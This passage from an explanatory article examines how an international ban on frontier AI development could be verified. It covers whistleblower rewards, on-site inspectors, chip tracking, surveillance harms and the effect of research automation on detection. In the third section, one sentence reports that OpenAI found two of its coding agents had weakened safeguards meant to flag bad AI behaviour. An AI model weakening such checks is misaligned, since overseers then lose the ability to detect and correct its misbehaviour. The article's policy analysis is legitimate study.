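Scher puts most hope in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect secret government projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards and promise asylum to informants' families. Arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow have long allowed each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and other equipment, and forbidden either to interfere with the other's monitoring.

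Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected both whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, partly because other treaties and laws already use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but no government has done so. Governments may be just as reluctant to use that right under an AI treaty.

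Known companies are easier to check, because inspectors know where they are. The American nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and auditors could work inside AI companies in the same way. An AI system could also read a company's code and experiment records and report only likely breaches, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to be sure this system was reliable. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

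Scher particularly favours checking the code for training runs on large, monitored computers for new methods. A hidden team could still discover a method, but these checks would make it much harder to use in a large model.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, systematically collects and analyses scientific publications. Scher thinks inspectors could look for AI researchers working alone in the same way, since some might publish banned research on principle or organise meetings about it.

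Flerov could infer a secret project from missing papers, but a ban would stop the whole field from publishing, so missing papers would be a weaker sign of hidden research. Analysts would have to look for other signs, such as a well-known researcher with no visible new job.

### Small clusters and secret data centres

Scher considers clusters of about eight H100 chips "effectively undetectable", because he knows of no method that could reliably find them all. Barnett estimates that a cluster of this size was enough to develop about half of the innovations he studied. Scher had not analysed detection methods in detail, so his view is a judgement, but it seems reasonable for equipment that fits in an ordinary room.

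Testing an idea in a large model takes more chips, which makes the work easier to detect. Scher also expects isolated researchers to contribute little unless many of them work on related problems or one of them finds a new approach to AI.

He considers secret data centres the hardest problem. A government could use one to test ideas and to run AI systems that produce more ideas. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking AI chips from the factory instead of trying to find hidden data centres later. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could monitor the supply. But they would also have to account for chips already sold, including smuggled ones. Most of the technical tools that Scher and Thiergart examined would take years to develop.

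A ban would also leave many people to monitor. Scher thinks tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance frontier AI. If there are 30,000 and their research effort falls to 1–10% of its earlier level, as he guesses, the banned work would still equal that of 300 to 3,000 full-time researchers.

### The risks of surveillance

Many of these measures would affect people who had done nothing wrong. *Article IX* of the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that inspectors could monitor the jobs and locations of former AI researchers. It would also allow interviews with scientists in neighbouring fields, whose research would still be legal. A government could use the same information to find critics or to intimidate scientists it disliked.

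Scher warns that bad actors could use verification for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Even well-meaning officials could do harm by applying the rules badly. After the China Initiative, scientists who had broken no rule changed topics because they feared investigation. Constant monitoring might have a similar effect on academics whose work is close to what an AI ban prohibits.

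False accusations would be common if inspectors relied on weak evidence. Suppose they give 10,000 researchers a lie detector test and 20 are secretly breaking the ban. If the test catches 80% of the guilty and wrongly flags 10% of the innocent, it will flag 16 violators and 998 innocent people. Scher includes lie detection among his 28 possible measures, though he acknowledges that scientists have not shown that it works for screening. He thinks even a weak signal could help inspectors decide where to look further, but in this example more than 98% of those investigations would be of innocent people.

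Whistleblower channels do much less harm than having inspectors watch everyone. They work best when many people know about a secret, which depends on people continuing to do the research.

### When AI systems do the research

OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how much of the company's research its coding agents were doing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates.

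| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% completed unaided | 46% completed unaided |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% completed unaided | 35% completed unaided |

The company cautioned that part of the increase may come from researchers changing which tasks they gave to agents. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

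People were still doing much of the work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development". But when OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. The choice was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that 60 people with agents might achieve about as much as 100 without them.

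Agents could also reduce the problems that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found in covert weapons programmes. A hidden project could run many copies of one capable model instead of persuading rare experts to join. Its managers would less often have to choose loyal people over competent ones, and the copies could share information without increasing the number of people who might leak the secret.

In her interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that new tools help unskilled users much, because someone has to recognise and solve the problems the tools create. Her examples came from biology, where AI cannot replace practice in a laboratory. AI research is done almost entirely on computers, so agents can do more of it, but OpenAI's figures show that the agents often still need a skilled person.

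Automation would make whistleblowing less effective because fewer people would know the secret. The table shows the chance that at least one person reports a hidden project within five years. The middle column assumes that each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it each year. The last column uses the rate for Biopreparat, about one report in 450,000 person-years, based on at least 30,000 people working there for about 15 years before Pasechnik revealed its scale.

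| People who know | If each has a 1% chance a year | At the Soviet rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 39% | 0.01% |

The Soviet rate is based on a single defection, so it is very rough. The table still shows that protecting and rewarding informants matters a great deal when a project is large, but may not be enough when only ten people know about it.

Scher thinks AI systems may eventually do all the research, so a hidden project would need only chips and a capable model. Running such a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so inspectors would have less to look for. The remaining defence would be to control the chips and the models. Companies could protect the weights of their most capable models from theft, though Scher doubts their security would stop a determined government. A treaty could also forbid anyone to train models that are good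 at AI research, but developers cannot yet reliably measure the upper limit of what a model can do.

Monitoring AI systems also raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Companies already screen customers' use of their models for other forbidden activities. They could extend these checks to banned research, but the checks would cover only models running on computers that inspectors can monitor. Scher and Thiergart also suggested training AI systems to refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. They thought this was probably feasible for the models of 2024 with a few years of work, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones.
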